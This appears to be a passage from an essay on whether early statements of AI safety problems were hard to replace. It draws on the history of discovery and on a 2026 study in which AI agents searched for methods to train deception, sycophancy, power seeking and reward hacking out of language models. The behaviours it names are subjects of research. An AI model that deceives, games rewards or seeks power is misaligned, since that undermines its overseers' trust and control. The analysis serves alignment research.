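AI safety problems include both kinds. Governments that relied on numerical targets could see in advance why it would matter if the targets failed, and Campbell and Goodhart stated the problem about a year apart. Security researchers and deep learning researchers found adversarial examples within about a year of each other, when companies were starting to depend on image recognition. Airlines and chemical plants were already suffering from the faults Bainbridge described.

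In the 1990s, anyone who bred simulated creatures could see that reward hacking was a nuisance, but it looked important only to someone who expected optimizers to become powerful and be used outside simulations. Recognizing the problem of scalable oversight depended even more on anticipating systems that didn't exist yet. If safety researchers hadn't stated these problems in general terms when they did, others probably wouldn't have done so soon, even though the specific observations behind them were common.

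The catastrophic risk doesn't fit neatly into Clancy's division. Hardly anything could matter more if the argument is right, but few researchers competed to work on it because people compete over what they believe is important, and experts as different as Samuel and LeCun thought the danger unreal. Some researchers began to take it seriously when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. If nobody had stated the general problem by then, someone very probably would have within a few years, since the systems were in public use and their faults were easy to see. On that guess, *Concrete Problems* stated the problem in 2016 perhaps six to ten years before someone else would have, and the people who began in 2000 were more than twenty years ahead.

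Early statements that had little effect give a rough check, because what happened after them resembles what would have happened without them. Schoenauer's group put faulty fitness functions in a title 17 years before *Concrete Problems*. Weld and Etzioni set out the problem of side effects in 1994, and the next treatment that *Concrete Problems* credits is Armstrong's in 2012, 18 years later. Waits this long fit a rate of 3 or 4 percent better than one of 10 percent. But they probably overstate the usual wait, because we see such a gap only when people overlooked the first statement, and they may have overlooked others in between.

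### In the air or hard to replace?

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Leading The Parade* that most famous scientists resemble someone walking in front of a marching band. If the leader turned down a side street, the band would hesitate briefly and then continue along the planned route. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so Wentworth thinks somebody would have invented it soon even without either of them. He calls leading the parade "the default for high-status historical scientists". The signs he looks for are that someone else made the discovery at about the same time or earlier, or that it came soon after a new instrument or new data made it possible.

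Wentworth's main exception is Claude Shannon's theory of information. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid its foundations about 20 years earlier, and as far as Wentworth knows, nobody made much progress towards the core ideas in between. No new data or tool had made the work possible. Shannon's theorems also "both pose and answer a whole new challenge", so he stated a problem that others had not seen as well as solving it. Wentworth expects that without Shannon the theory would have taken decades.

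In the LessWrong discussion *leading the parade*, one reader replied that two discoverers don't make a parade. The reader doubted that more than about five people alive at the time could have invented calculus, and pointed out that nobody else published on natural selection in the year and a half between Darwin and Wallace's joint paper and *On the Origin of Species*. Merton had made the related point that we can learn little from the number of successful discoverers. The reader thought creating things requires several conditions at once, including having "the right questions in the first place", and that the set of people who could have done any particular great thing is "often quite small". Another reader suggested asking how far behind the third contender was.

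The two sides also disagree about Shannon. A reader on one side thought Alan Turing had been close to information theory because he had invented a logarithmic unit for the weight of evidence. Someone on the other side replied that treating information as a logarithm was only a small part of what Shannon did. The estimate of how many years Shannon saved depends on whether Turing's idea counts as the same as his.

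Wentworth also asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One candidate, from a list produced with help from language models, was Edward Lorenz's work on chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Lorenz noticed chaos in a computer simulation in 1961. An objector pointed out that far more people would soon be running such simulations, and argued that if Lorenz had been hard to replace, it would be a strange coincidence that someone found chaos so early in the history of computers. Someone who replied accepted the argument.

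Reward hacking as a local fault resembles chaos, since almost anyone who runs an optimizer long enough will encounter it. The general argument about catastrophe is more like Shannon's theory, because nobody needed a new instrument to make it. Good published a full version in 1970, and the idea then went largely undeveloped for decades. The comparison is imperfect because engineers quickly recognized the value of Shannon's theory, whereas many who heard the argument about AI rejected it. The long gap may therefore reflect disbelief more than difficulty.

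Neither position has to be true of every discovery. When Wentworth asked GPT-4 about individual discoveries, it called nearly all of them replaceable and usually gave the same generic argument about multiple discovery. An argument that applies equally well to every discovery can't help anyone decide which problem statements to fund.

Another reply to Wentworth questions whether a field always develops in the same direction. If petrol cars had not got ahead of electric ones, engineers might have spent a century improving electric cars instead. Similarly, researchers could have gone in another direction if someone else had stated the problem. A similar list by someone from aviation might have started with Bainbridge, whom *Concrete Problems* didn't cite. Researchers would then still have had the warning, but not the same research agenda.

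### Discoveries that came too soon

Stating a problem early saves time only if somebody can use the statement. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if people can't connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was Oswald Avery's discovery, published with two colleagues in 1944, that DNA can carry hereditary traits from one bacterium to another. Stent argued that it had little immediate effect on genetics because most scientists thought DNA was too monotonous a molecule to hold genetic information, so they could not see what to do with the result.

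Stent also cites Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in peas, which was published in 1866 but received little attention until 1900, when several botanists reported similar results. Mendel was more than 30 years ahead, so by Wentworth's test he was hard to replace. But biologists began to use his laws at about the time they would have found them anyway. Someone can therefore make a discovery long before anyone else would have and still change very little.

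Good's 1970 argument fits Stent's description fairly well. A computer scientist who accepted every step would still have had trouble turning it into an experiment, since no machine could then plan against its operators. *The First Law of Robotics* fits less well, because Weld and Etzioni gave planning researchers a method they could have built on at once. Its neglect must have had another cause. Perhaps few people then thought software agents would do much harm.

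When a problem is stated before others can work on it, the useful contribution may come from the person who restates it once they can. Amodei and colleagues did something like this in 2016 when they described older worries in terms of reinforcement learning and proposed experiments. Many people could have supplied the examples, but fewer knew both the worries and the current methods well enough to connect them. That number was growing with the field.

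### Ten problems that came with the assignment

If AI systems can do research, they may change which contributions are hard to replace. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Chen and colleagues, not the agents, identified the problems to work on, choosing ones that researchers had already studied widely and that a model in public use could plausibly show.

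For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 received a definition of the behaviour, the names of three to five benchmarks that measured it, and the model's starting score on each. They read a survey of earlier work, proposed training methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. They could see one another's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

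closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.6 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 and reaches 0.8, it has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closes half the gap on one benchmark and none on another gets √(0.5 × 0) = 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.25. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by fixing only what a single benchmark measured.

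On all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

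The agents also converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents ran on the same model and shared a survey and a leaderboard, so these were not independent discoveries. Still, the convergence suggests that once people have defined a failure and built several ways to measure it, a competent remedy may be easy for someone else to find.

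The agents' results depended heavily on the definition and the benchmarks. When agents optimized only one benchmark, their results did not generalize. Chen and colleagues propose that "a human chooses or builds the benchmarks a failure is scored on" while agents search for promising methods, which people then refine. For a failure that nobody has described, they write, the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against", meaning no score to improve step by step. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. If solutions become that cheap, well-specified problems become the scarcer contribution.

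This supports the view that problem statements are necessary, but it doesn't show that they are hard to replace. Chen and colleagues never asked the agents to find an undescribed failure, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have succeeded. The ten failures were also well known, so many people could have listed them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI systems from those of earlier ones. If this worked, the rediscovery rate for problem statements would rise too, at least for problems that resemble past ones.

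Problems that don't resemble past ones would be harder to hand over to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard for people to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Deciding whether a list of known failures is complete seems to be one of these tasks. If the agents overlooked a failure that nobody had described, no benchmark score would fall, and their developers could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.
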